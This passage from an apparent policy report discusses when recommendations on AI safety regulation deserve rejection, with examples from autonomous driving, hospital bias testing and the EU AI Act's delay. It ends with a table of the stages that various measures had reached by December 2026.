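The EU's delay suggests a further cause: lawmakers wrote the duties before the standards for meeting them were finished. Companies that don't know how to meet a legal requirement tend to respond with paperwork, so postponing the duties may do less harm than enforcing them on time would have. But the delay still leaves job applicants and suspects without those protections for another 16 months.

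### When a recommendation deserves to be rejected

An unadopted recommendation isn't necessarily a failure, because the recommendation itself may be wrong. The NTSB can close a recommendation as "Reconsidered" when the recipient persuades it that the idea was mistaken or unnecessary, and it can accept an alternative that achieves the same aim. A regulator may also reasonably disagree with the board, because it has to weigh the cost of a proposal and the board, which investigates crashes, does not.

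A common recommendation is to have a person review every decision, but if the system is already accurate, reviewers may add more errors than they remove. An agency with such a system would be right to reject this recommendation and offer a second reviewer or a review of uncertain cases instead.

One recommendation is that every hospital should test every tool for bias in every group of patients. Small hospitals have too few cases to do this well, and some of those that don't test for bias may have decided against it for this reason. The recommendation makes more sense if it is addressed to developers.

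A regulator that had to approve each change to a car's software might have caught the release that sent Waymo's cars past school buses, but it would also have delayed the repair. The Netherlands has proposed that UN regulators supervise how a company manages changes to its AI, which would avoid re-approving each updated model. This is reasonable for small updates from a company with a good record, but Waymo's faulty change probably looked small too, so the company should still have to test the complete car for each update.

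Sometimes a recommendation has a sound aim but needs better wording. A group called Sentient Futures asked the UN's experts to count animals as road users. Some of the experts wondered whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The draft already listed animal behaviours that cars should handle, and the experts agreed to keep discussing the definition.

An organisation that rejects a recommendation should explain why in writing, give its evidence and state what it will do instead. Others can then check its reasoning, which they can't do if it never replies. If it objects to the cost, it should state the cost. If it predicts side effects, it should state how large they would have to be to justify the refusal.

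### Stages reached by December 2026

| Sector | Measure | Who has to act | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Safety management, safety case and monitoring under the UN rules | Manufacturers seeking approval in countries that apply the 1958 agreement | Approved by vote; legally required from about the end of January 2027 |
| Driving | The same measures in the United States | Developers of driverless cars | Recommended; voluntary federal guidance in preparation |
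| Driving | Software update for stopped school buses | Waymo | Carried out; federal query open on whether it was adequate |
| Driving | Driver monitoring that adds up short glances away | Ford | Recommended; Ford has promised only to consider it |
| Health care | Local tests for accuracy | American hospitals | Reported by 61% of users in 2023 and 82% in 2024; not inspected |
| Health care | Local tests for bias | American hospitals | Reported by 44% of users in 2023 and 74% in 2024; not inspected |
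| Finance | Kill switches for trading algorithms | Trading firms in the EU | Legally required |
| Finance | A named person accountable for AI | British financial firms | Reported by 84% of firms surveyed in 2024 |
| Public services | The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Developers and deployers in the EU | In law, but not applicable until 2 December 2027 |
| Policing | No arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo lineup | Detroit police | Legally required by a settlement; no known wrongful arrests since, but the cause is unclear |
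| AI agents | Published safety results | Developers of 30 prominent agents | Carried out for five agents by the end of 2025 |
| Frontier AI | External auditor | Six companies in the White House accord | Promised for 31 December 2026 |
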